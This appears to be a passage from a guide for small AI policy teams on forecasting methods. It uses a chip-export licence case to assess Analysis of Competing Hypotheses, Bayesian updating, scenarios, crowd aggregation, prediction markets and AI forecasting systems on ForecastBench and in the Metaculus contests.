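$$P(H_i \mid E_1, E_2) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E_1 \mid H_i)\,P(E_2 \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E_1 \mid H_j)\,P(E_2 \mid H_j)}$$

The starting probabilities here are equal, so they cancel, and bargaining gets 0.18 / 0.27, or 67%. (Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, under any given hypothesis, one piece of evidence doesn't make the other more likely.)

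The two methods give different results because ACH ignores the strength of the evidence. The promise of a review is six times as likely under bargaining as under a security policy, while the briefing favours security policy by only 7 to 3. Together they favour bargaining by about 2.6 to 1, but an inconsistency count treats them as cancelling out.

ACH has a finer scale, from −2 for "highly inconsistent" to +2 for "highly consistent", but only the negative ratings count towards the score. A hypothesis with four strong points in its favour and one strong point against scores −2, so it ranks below one with no support and one mild point against, which scores −1. The method therefore tends to favour hypotheses too vague to conflict with much evidence. "Administrative delay" could become this vague if the team never specified what a delay should look like.

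Heuer's emphasis on inconsistency comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that evidence can refute a scientific law but never prove it. Critics think ACH misapplies the idea. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but a briefing on smuggling can't refute the claim that the suspension is a bargaining move, because governments can act for both reasons at once.

ACH also leaves out starting probabilities, because its matrix has no place for a base rate. Commerce had issued its November chip rule less than three months earlier, so a forecaster might reasonably begin with 70% on security policy, 20% on bargaining and 10% on delay. The same evidence then gives 56%, 41% and 2%, which puts security policy ahead, but the ACH score remains a tie. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that ACH can diverge from Bayes' theorem when the starting probabilities are far from equal, and in policy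 questions they usually are.

The choice of method does not change the decision on this lease. The developer should sign in Malaysia only if the chance of never getting a licence is below 20%, and even the lower figure for a lasting security policy is 26%. If the threshold were 40%, Bayes' rule with equal starting probabilities would support signing in Malaysia, while treating the tie as even odds would support signing at home.

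### Tests of ACH

Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and others ran the most direct test, a randomised trial with 50 working British analysts who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami wrote it up in 2018, and *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) recounts it. Half the analysts had just been trained in ACH and had to use it. The other half got the training afterwards and could work as they liked.

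All the participants read about a man from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of its people. They learned how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe and which traits the man had, then estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities calculated using Bayes' rule.

| | ACH group | Other group | Ideal |
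|---|---|---|---|
| Total of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1.00 |
| Average error per probability | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Correlation with the correct ranking of tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation of ratings of the evidence with its true usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

Random numbers would have given an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. With 25 people in each group, the gap in error between them could easily have arisen by chance. ACH appears not to have helped, but it may not have hurt either. It made analysts much better at telling useful evidence from useless evidence, but this did not lead to better probabilities. Among analysts without ACH, those who judged the evidence well also gave more accurate probabilities. In the ACH group there was almost no such link, perhaps because the scoring rule interfered with using what they had noticed to reach their conclusions.

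Dhami and colleagues report that 80% of the analysts in the other group rearranged the information into an ACH-style matrix without being told to. The trial therefore compared two groups that mostly used matrices, which weakens it as a test of them. Most of the ACH group also ignored the instruction to count only inconsistent evidence, so the trial gives little reason to recommend that rule.

Another objection is that real intelligence doesn't come with exact percentages. Karvetski and Mandel's *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020) therefore gave 227 Canadian graduates six police cases, with evidence in words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The cases had no exact right answer, so the study tested whether people's judgments were consistent with one another and with their own readings of the evidence. The ACH group did no better than people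 without a technique. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as support for whichever one it mentioned. In the chip case, this would be like hearing that there is an even chance the suspension is about the summit and counting that as a point for bargaining.

Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people judged probabilities before and after using ACH. Their individual accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of a group without ACH. But the ACH users' pooled judgments were better before they used it, and the advantage grew with the size of the pool, which matters to any institution that wants to average its forecasters' judgments. Martha Whitesmith gave 46 people, mostly staff and students at a London university, a scenario adapted from the Iraqi weapons case. The version of ACH that the British government teaches its analysts had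 no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the extra weight people give to evidence because of its place in the order.

A few results are more favourable. Artner and colleagues cite a military study from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one of two experiments. They also cite a 2004 experiment, with just 24 participants, in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no intelligence background.

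Coulthart's review is the best evidence for structured techniques. He took a random sample of more than 2,000 studies and concluded that there was moderate to strong support for ACH, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. But he also found that weighing the evidence seemed to matter more than looking for evidence against a hypothesis, and an experiment with 21 graduate students suggested the same. This is hard to reconcile with support for ACH, whose distinctive feature is looking for evidence against hypotheses. Mandel and his co-authors rejected the conclusion about ACH because the studies behind it were small or badly controlled and mostly did not measure accuracy.

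Later reviews have gone against ACH. One, covering six experiments reported in seven articles, concluded that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit for judgment and may do harm, although parts of it might be useful. Another found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but not for ACH. Mandel, Dhami and Karvetski contributed to much of this research, so more studies by researchers who haven't taken part in the debate would be useful. Still, after more than 25 years, nobody has produced a large trial in which ACH made professional analysts more accurate.

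Welton Chang, Tetlock and others have suggested why a sensible-looking procedure might fail. Correcting one bias can create its opposite. A technique that makes analysts doubt themselves will help the overconfident, but Mandel's work on analysts' real forecasts found that they were already too cautious. Every additional rating also adds noise. Because ACH never defines *consistent*, two analysts could follow its instructions, agree on every likelihood in the licence table and still reach different conclusions. One might rate 0.1 as "highly inconsistent", which breaks the tie in favour of bargaining, while the other rates it "inconsistent".

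Swapping the rows and columns of the ACH matrix may reduce confirmation bias. Dhami and colleagues gave 161 people at a British university two hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence, with the ratings already filled in. With the standard ACH layout, 62% chose the hypothesis that looks better if one counts only the supporting evidence. With hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns, only 39% did, possibly because people find it easier to read all the evidence on one hypothesis before moving to the next. This is a single experiment with a very simple task, but the change is easy to make. The same researchers found that only 19% of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets relied on supporting evidence alone, even with the standard layout, so confirmation bias may be less common among analysts than Heuer feared.

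### Dissent and brainstorming

Devil's advocacy is the usual remedy for groupthink. The team appoints one member to build the strongest case against a judgment most of them share, using the same evidence. The others must answer that case or change their minds. If everyone in the chip case thinks the suspension is a bargaining move, the advocate might point out that it covers the same region as the November rule, that the rule was meant to stop Chinese customers from using chips remotely, and that officials would promise a review whatever they intended.

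The evidence for devil's advocacy is mixed but more encouraging than for ACH. Coulthart found that conflict tends to improve analysis, but Artner and colleagues cite studies in which a devil's advocate didn't lead people to re-examine their assumptions and sometimes left them more confident in their existing view. That could happen because everyone knows the advocate is playing a part, so a view that withstands the challenge seems proven. A small team can avoid this by having everyone write down a probability privately, then asking whoever is furthest from the average to argue for their estimate, since that person actually believes it.

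Research on brainstorming also suggests that people should list ideas alone before discussing them. Five people talking in a room produce fewer distinct ideas than five people who work alone and then merge their lists. Coulthart likewise found that working face to face made people less creative. For the chip case, each person should spend ten minutes alone listing possible explanations for the suspension before anyone mentions the summit.

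### Scenarios and indicators

Scenario building is meant to keep forecasters from anchoring on the present or offering a single prediction in which current trends continue. In the common version, a team combines two possible outcomes for each of two uncertainties to get four futures, as CSET's forecasting project did. The team then describes how each future would come about and works out what it would do in each.

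For the suspension, the uncertainties could be whether the summit produces a deal and whether officials see remote use of chips as a military threat.

| | Officials see no serious threat | Officials see a military threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Summit produces a deal** | Licences resume in March | Licences resume, but data centres must report who rents the chips |
| **Summit fails** | The suspension drags on as leverage | The suspension becomes a permanent ban |

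The top right-hand scenario justifies the exercise. The developer had been arguing about whether licences would return, and it now has a reason to ask whether the Malaysian data centre can identify its customers. If it can't, the developer may want to negotiate over that before signing anything.

Building scenarios can make forecasts less accurate, however, as it did in two experiments by Tetlock that Artner and colleagues cite. A probable cause is the *unpacking effect*, in which people give the parts of an event a higher total probability than the whole. In two other experiments, undergraduates estimated the chance of a terrorist attack, and also the chance of one by Al Qaeda and of one by anybody else. The separate estimates added up to 2.4 times the estimate for an attack of any kind. The analysts in the tribes trial showed the same effect when they gave four probabilities that added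 up to well over 1. An executive team given four vivid scenarios for the chip trade could easily overestimate their combined probability in the same way.

Heuer and his co-author Randolph Pherson replied that intelligence agencies use scenarios only to outline futures that officials may face, not to predict. Analysts disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Some think numbers draw attention away from the less likely futures, while others think officials need the numbers. The safest course for a small team is to record its forecast before it builds the scenarios. If it later gives each scenario a probability, the probabilities should add up to 100%.

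An indicator list is a set of observable signs, chosen in advance, that would count as evidence for or against a scenario or hypothesis. It helps keep analysts from explaining away new developments as they arrive. To build one, the team works backwards from each scenario to the events that should come before it, keeps those much more likely under one scenario than under the others, and decides who will check for them and when.

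"Growing tension with China" is a poor indicator because it is vague and fits most of the hypotheses. "The suspension is still in force two weeks after the summit" is a good one. Suppose the team judges in advance that this has a likelihood of 0.2 under bargaining, 0.9 under security policy and 0.4 under delay. If it happens, the probabilities of 67%, 26% and 7% from the licence table become 34%, 59% and 7%, which makes security policy the most likely hypothesis. Because the team wrote down the numbers in February, it is harder for anyone to claim in March that the bargaining is just taking longer than expected.

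Artner and colleagues found that most of the scenario papers in one of their samples of real intelligence papers had no concrete indicators, and others had indicators too general to detect or measure. They also noted that indicators come from past cases, which may not resemble the next one. Indicators have a great advantage over the other techniques, though, because anyone can turn them into forecast questions with dates and resolution criteria and then score the team's record on them.

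### Tests with AI systems

An AI model can run through any of these procedures in minutes, so the usual complaint that they take too long no longer applies. Two studies have tested whether this helps. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave four models from 2024 the same 100 forecasting questions with 38 different prompts. The baseline prompt asked only for a probability. Others added an instruction borrowed from research on human judgment, such as listing pros and cons or holding a *premortem* (imagining that the forecast has failed and asking why).

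| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Weigh pros and cons | −0.009 |
| Hold a premortem | −0.008 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Reason in Bayesian terms | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them, select one | +0.033 |

None of the improvements was statistically significant, and only the two harmful effects in the last rows were clear. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, close to the 0.25 that anyone gets by always forecasting 50%. The Bayesian reasoning prompt made forecasts worse, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing ACH with Bayes' rule. Forecasts made with that prompt were the furthest from 50%, by 20 points on average compared with 13 for the plain prompt, and were often wrong. Bayes' rule depends on the likelihoods that go into it, and invented likelihoods can produce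 an extreme answer that looks precise.

A newer study, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), tested models on proposing hypotheses worth investigating, which is closer to what the techniques were designed for. The researchers built 988 cases from documents such as accident reports, financial analyses and scientific papers, with the conclusions removed. They gave the task to 15 models, then had another model compare the answers in pairs to produce chess-style ratings. In a separate check on 1,500 comparisons, the judge's rankings of the models closely matched those of human experts. Each model also did the task a second time with a library of 12 techniques adapted from Heuer and Pherson's textbook, including ACH and structured brainstorming.

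Without the techniques, the best and worst models were about 365 points apart. The techniques raised the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, by 88 points and lowered one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, by nearly 60, but across all 15 models, initial strength was almost unrelated to gain. Zhong and colleagues noticed that the procedure, which is meant to widen the range of candidate hypotheses, sometimes narrowed it. Newer models have since overtaken all 15, so the specific figures will go out of date. It therefore makes sense for a team to test the model it uses with and without a technique before adopting that technique routinely.

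### What accuracy tests miss

Defenders of the techniques say that such tests of accuracy measure the wrong thing. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, whose job is to help the coach beat the other team, not to predict the score. On this view, the techniques are useful because they open an analyst's reasoning to inspection, widen the range of outcomes people consider, and help produce insight.

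The best evidence for the second benefit comes from a pilot review by Artner and colleagues. They read 63 documents from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found signs of a structured technique in 18 of them. Scenarios were by far the most common technique, and none of the documents openly used ACH. The 18 documents considered a broader range of outcomes and did better on the ICD 203 standard for alternative analysis. The others mostly assumed that current trends would continue, although many were excellent in other ways.

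The review can't show that the techniques caused the difference. Analysts may choose scenarios when a subject already has many possible outcomes, and the reviewers knew which papers used the techniques. The researchers also didn't check whether the broader papers turned out to be right. They presented the study as a pilot and called for controlled experiments with groups of analysts. Even so, a paper that discusses only one future can't prepare its readers for another, and for officials and executives, that preparation may matter more than a small improvement in Brier score.

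The case for openness to inspection is stronger in principle. Heuer recommended ACH to analysts who wanted to leave an audit trail, and a matrix lets a colleague point to the exact cell they dispute. But an audit trail is useful only if it records how the analyst reached the conclusion. If analysts fill in a matrix afterwards to satisfy a rule, it will mislead readers. Artner and colleagues also warned about box-checking, and found that most scenario papers in one sample didn't explain where the scenarios came from.

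The claim about insight is the hardest to assess because hardly anybody has measured it. Practitioners often say that the techniques help them see a problem in a new way, though many doubt that the techniques can replace expertise. An IARPA-funded experiment compared unaided reasoning, a technique with a fixed order of steps, and a flexible web tool that let people choose their own order. The flexible tool produced the best reasoning. This suggests that some structure helps and that rigid sequences may be the problem, which is consistent with the ACH trial, where analysts kept their matrices but dropped the scoring rule.

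In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used structured analytic techniques. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, yet Coulthart found no significant relation between time pressure and use. Use was associated with training and with belief in the techniques' value. An AI policy team that adopts a technique without explaining its purpose should expect people to stop using it.

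### What a small AI policy team should keep

A team of three or four people can't run a dozen techniques, and the evidence doesn't suggest it should. It should reserve the key assumptions check for decisions that are expensive to reverse, such as a lease or a multi-year grant. The check should produce a short list of the assumptions that would make the plan fail if they were false, with the name of the person watching each one.

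The team should make indicator lists regularly. Each indicator needs a date, a source and a probability so that the team can score it alongside its other forecast questions.

Scenarios are worth a half-day once or twice a year, and after an unexpected shock. Their purpose is to find preparations that would help in several futures, such as a contract clause that lets the developer leave Malaysia without penalty if licences stop. The team shouldn't take its probabilities from them.

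When nobody objects to a big judgment, the team should look for someone who sincerely disagrees with it. If nobody on the team does, it can pay an outside expert who does for an afternoon. Brainstorming should begin with people silently writing lists.

The team should keep ACH's list of hypotheses and its matrix, with hypotheses in the rows, but drop the inconsistency score. The list and matrix are more useful for asking why something happened, as with the suspended licences, than for asking whether a bill will pass. Each person should start from a base rate, consider how all the evidence bears on each hypothesis, and write down probabilities that add up to 100%. Rough likelihoods can help people see which piece of evidence affects the result most, but if Bayes' rule gives an answer that looks far too confident, the likelihoods are probably wrong. Averaging the team's answers will then usually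 improve accuracy more than another round of structured analysis. In the trial with the 50 analysts, adjusting each person's four probabilities to add up to 1 and then averaging everyone's answers removed 61% of the error.

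## Crowds, markets and AI systems as forecasters

Averaging a few analysts' answers removes much of their random error. Between 2010 and 2015, IARPA's Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme funded a much larger test of what else makes a crowd accurate.

### The ACE tournament

ACE was a contest between five university-based research groups. Each recruited its own forecasters and sent IARPA a daily probability for every open question on world politics and economics. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a test of competing views on whether forecasters' judgment can improve. The groups had to beat the simple average of forecasts from a control group run by IARPA. The Good Judgment Project did so by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), and IARPA then dropped the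 other four groups.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to different working conditions to measure what each part of its method added. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, credits training, teaming and tracking with improving accuracy. The training took about an hour and taught people to look for comparable past cases, watch for common biases and average multiple estimates. The book puts the gain from training at roughly 10% over the following year. Teams, whose members shared information and discussed their reasons, were 23% more accurate than people working alone. Tracking put the top 2% of forecasters after the first year into elite teams, where their accuracy improved by a further 50% on average.

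Forecasters who rank at the top one year usually do worse the next, because their ranking was partly luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) found that superforecasters showed no such decline in either of the next two years. Working in elite teams may partly explain this, but skill was fairly stable among ordinary participants too. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Tetlock and his co-authors analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events. The more accurate people tended to score higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness.

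The gains from training and teams may be smaller than these figures suggest. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalyses the data with item response theory, a method from exam marking that estimates people's ability and the difficulty of questions together. The original conclusions looked different once the analysis controlled for differences in how people participated. For example, people who answer in a question's last week can appear more skilled than those who answer in its first week because they have far more information.

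### Combining a crowd's probabilities

The project's best forecasts did not come from a plain average. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. If three forecasters say 80%, 50% and 50%, the average is 60%, but double weight for the first, who has the best record, makes it 65%. The last step pushed the result away from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*:

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

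Here $f$ is the crowd's average, $t$ is the adjusted forecast and $a$ sets the strength of the push. With $a = 1$, the forecast doesn't change. With $f = 0.7$ and $a = 2.2$, $t$ is about 0.87. The formula raises the crowd's odds to the power $a$, so a forecast of 70%, which is odds of 7 to 3 or 2.33 to 1, becomes odds of about 6.5 to 1.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* explains why moving an average forecast further from 50% can make it more accurate. First, a forecaster who believes 98% has little room to err upwards and plenty to err downwards, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Taking the median avoids this. Second, each forecaster stays closer to 50% to allow for not knowing what the others know.

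Suppose three lawyers start at 50% on whether a court will suspend New York's reporting duty. One knows the judge, another has studied the state's brief, and the third has spoken to officials in Washington, and each moves to 70%. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 2.33 × 2.33 × 2.33, about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, the same result as setting $a$ to 3. If all three had read the same memo instead, they would share one piece of evidence and the right answer would still be 70%. Setting $a$ to 2.2 therefore amounts to assuming that the crowd has slightly more than two independent pieces of evidence.

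Moving the forecast from 70% to 87% improves the Brier score only if events that the crowd puts at 70% happen more than 78% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts. A team can check this once enough of its questions have resolved, but until then it would be guessing at $a$. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* treats the freedom to choose $a$ as a reason for scepticism, even though the method has done well on geopolitical questions.

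The formula can be badly wrong for rare shocks because it pushes forecasts away from 50%, when it should push them away from the base rate. Suppose a type of export rule arrives in 5% of years, and three analysts with independent evidence each raise their estimate to 10%. With $a = 2.2$, the formula turns their 10% into 0.8%, while combining their evidence properly gives 33%.

AI forecasts probably need even less extremizing. In Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best*, a survey of bot makers after a spring 2026 tournament, bots that extremized tended to score lower, though the correlation (−0.30 across 41 bots) wasn't statistically significant. The result makes sense because several runs of one model on the same search results share most of their evidence. A small team should start with the median of its members' forecasts, without extremizing.

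### Markets and polls

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance. In a prediction poll, each person states a probability and the organiser combines them, as the Good Judgment Project did.

Traders profit only when they know something the price doesn't yet reflect, so well-informed people have a reason to bet more and others to stay out. In effect, the price gives more weight to the views of well-informed people. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging works almost entirely by cancelling noise, whereas markets also reduce bias and bring out more of the information people hold.

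The organiser of a poll has to supply this another way. Pavel Atanasov and other members of the project ran an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons, some in a market and others in polls. Market prices were more accurate than the polls' simple average in both seasons. But team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with better records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when an institution can still act on the forecast.

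Both methods can give good probabilities across large numbers of questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

Thin trading can leave prices wrong. Suppose a contract on a political shock costs 5 cents when the true chance is 2%. To correct the price, a trader has to buy the other side for 95 cents, with an expected profit of 3 cents. Over a year, that is a return of about 3%, and a savings account may do better unless the platform pays interest. Prices for unlikely events can therefore stay too high for months. Many questions on an AI policy team's list, such as whether Commerce will license a shipment to one Malaysian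 data centre, are unlikely to attract a market at all.

The wording of questions also causes trouble, because people with money at stake look for gaps between a question's intended meaning and its written rules. In January 2026 US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, decided that the raid did not count as an invasion, so people who had bet on an invasion lost their money. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander also mentions bettors who threatened journalists to suppress news that would cost them money, though he thinks such cases are rare.

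Maduro's capture also raised the problem of inside information. Shortly before the raid, an anonymous trader on Polymarket bet about $30,000 that Maduro would lose power by the end of the month, and made more than $400,000. The next month OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential company information to trade on prediction markets.

Insider trading can make a market's price more accurate, but it can harm whoever the information belongs to. In the second week of November 2026, any official who had seen the 132-page chip rule could have bet on its publication. Exporters and Chinese buyers who saw the price jump would have known to hurry. Worse, an official or an executive can change a decision to suit a bet, for example by delaying an announcement until the day after the contract's deadline. An AI developer or agency should forbid staff to bet on decisions they can influence or learn about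 at work. It can still collect their forecasts in a private poll or, as US intelligence agencies did for years, run an internal market without real money.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecasting system is usually a general-purpose language model with a *scaffold*, a program that guides the model through a research process. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) describes one of the strongest systems, made by the company Cassi. Such a system could forecast, for example, whether the US Commerce Department will license a chip shipment to Malaysia by 28 February.

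1. A model breaks the question into smaller ones, such as how many licences Commerce has granted since November, and writes search queries for them.
2. The system retrieves web pages and filters them for relevance and date.
3. Several different models each produce a forecast.
4. Another model reads their reasoning and settles on a final probability.
5. If the question comes from a prediction platform and the forecast is far from the market price, a model reviews it and may adjust it.

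The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. xAI did about as well in the same round with a much simpler system. It gave Grok search tools and a way to run code, then averaged eight of its forecasts.

Alexander asked a commercial system from FutureSearch whether respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how one read the question. Their agreement doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate, and nobody can score them until 2040, but a human team would have needed weeks and perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. Simpler systems cost even less than FutureSearch's. The 15 best prize-winning bots in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 spent about $1.40 a question.

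Human forecasters rarely have time to read as widely as these systems do. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company whose agent read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he has changed his mind.

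### The July 2026 result

Each round of the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Dataset questions are generated automatically from published data series on subjects such as armed conflict, share prices and the economy. Market questions come from the public forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and from the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

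In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The evidence was p-values of 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two submissions, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's. If Cassi were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. None of the p-values is close to the usual significance threshold of 0.05. However, a high p-value can't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, because testing them on too few questions can also produce one.

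AI systems had caught up on dataset questions in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for those questions. Dataset questions were the easier half for AI systems, because a model can look up a long data series and calculate a base rate much faster than a person can. The institute gave more importance to Cassi becoming the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events.

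The gap has barely widened since. According to *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026), superforecasters scored 68.9 in autumn 2026, the best AI systems 68.8, the general public 62.8 and ordinary language models just over 61. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for how hard the questions were. Always answering 50% scores 50, and 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097. Harford points out that both people and machines are closer to 50 than to a perfect 100.

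### The 2024 baseline

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament team, published the sharpest reply. It sells superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and hardly updating, while the AI systems have kept improving. Superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts in teams, an approach the ACE research found to be more accurate. The questions also didn't come from people with decisions to make. For example, one market question asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo.

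The latest AI systems have also answered entirely different questions from the superforecasters. ForecastBench adjusts scores for the estimated difficulty of each question, but the institute admits that the comparison becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a detailed analysis by a pseudonymous writer, found that the superforecasters' market score depends on only 57 resolved questions. Their published index on those questions fell 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed, because the questions used to set the scale had become harder.

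Some of these criticisms have good answers. The Forecasting Research Institute tested its adjustment in simulations, and the resulting rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* also pointed out that the format favours the humans, because it compares a single AI system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The institute promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no result had appeared by early December. Good Judgment expects a one-off round to help only temporarily and would prefer a continuous contest with updates.

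### Copying the market

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so a high score on market questions may partly reflect the ability to read the price in the prompt.

Dominus tested this by comparing 527 forecasters with the price they had been shown. 442 forecasters did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Without the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better. Luck would produce about two such results across that many entries, but others had singled out both before the analysis, which makes luck a less convincing explanation. ForecastBench's own simple models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by repeating the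 price unchanged.

The research firm Vaticinus examined 25 ForecastBench rounds in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). It concluded that bigger models had not improved on the price in two years, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much information in the one round available. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market and wrote that it had relied heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 decision, the superforecasters correctly put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s.

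Superforecasters also saw the ForecastBench prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. Similarity to a price also doesn't show how a system reached its forecast. Where a liquid market exists, a user may not care whether a good forecast came from the price, but this matters a great deal to an AI policy team because most of its questions have no market to copy. The figure of 51.5 is too pessimistic for those questions because the models that earned it had no search tools. A contest in which bots research fresh questions and can't see the humans' answers is more informative.

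### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus has run such a contest since 2024, between a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a team of the ten best bots. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals have three days on each question and can read one another's forecasts and comments, which addresses Good Judgment's complaint about people working alone. Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It selects the bot team on separate questions, so that bots don't make the team through a lucky run in the contest itself.

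For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
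| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the professionals put 70% on the outcome that happened, a score of −20.03 corresponds to the bots putting 57% on it, and −0.26 to 69.8%. The −0.26 is the latest figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. Its p-value was 0.935, so the season gives no real evidence that the professionals were better. Good Judgment had quoted an earlier Metaculus statement that professionals led "by a large margin", but the results of the two 2026 seasons have made that statement out of date.

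The best individual humans are still ahead of the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. According to Metaculus, the bots scored +3.47 on numerical questions in the spring, but −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and −5.02 on multiple choice, although there were only 99 questions in all. The contest's questions resolve within months, so the results can't show who is better at forecasting events several years away. The spring questions included one on AI policy, which asked whether Anthropic would still be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May.

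Nobody knows whether bots will now start to outperform human forecasters. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. Bots and humans were nearly level for two seasons, which fits that prediction. The same results would also fit bots that are still improving and happened to be passing the human level in 2026. Another year of contests should help to show which explanation is right.

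### What cheap forecasts change for a small team

A team of three that follows 40 questions can have a commercial system answer all of them every Monday. At $8 per answer, that comes to $16,640 a year, much less than another analyst would cost. The team can set an alert for when a forecast crosses the probability that would change a decision, such as the 20% threshold in the Malaysian lease. It can also test several wordings of a question before choosing one. If small changes in a question's rules move the forecast from 5% to 60%, as they might well have for RAND's question on chip controls, the team should find out why before an executive sees the forecast.

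Running a few systems is better than running one or running many. In the summer contest, the ten best bots scored −0.26 as a team, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. In the spring, the strongest bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

The team still has to decide which questions matter and judge whether the answers depend on information that isn't on the web, such as a call from an official or an unpublished draft. A system that draws on 212 sources can miss what one person in the building knows, so whoever uses the forecast should ask what information the model could not have had. Querying a commercial forecaster also carries a risk, because a regulator that types in an unannounced rule has disclosed it to the vendor.

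Decisions usually need *conditional forecasts*, such as the chance of a stricter chip rule if a developer testifies to Congress and the chance if it doesn't. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) was written, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement and that the systems were still behind the top superforecasters.

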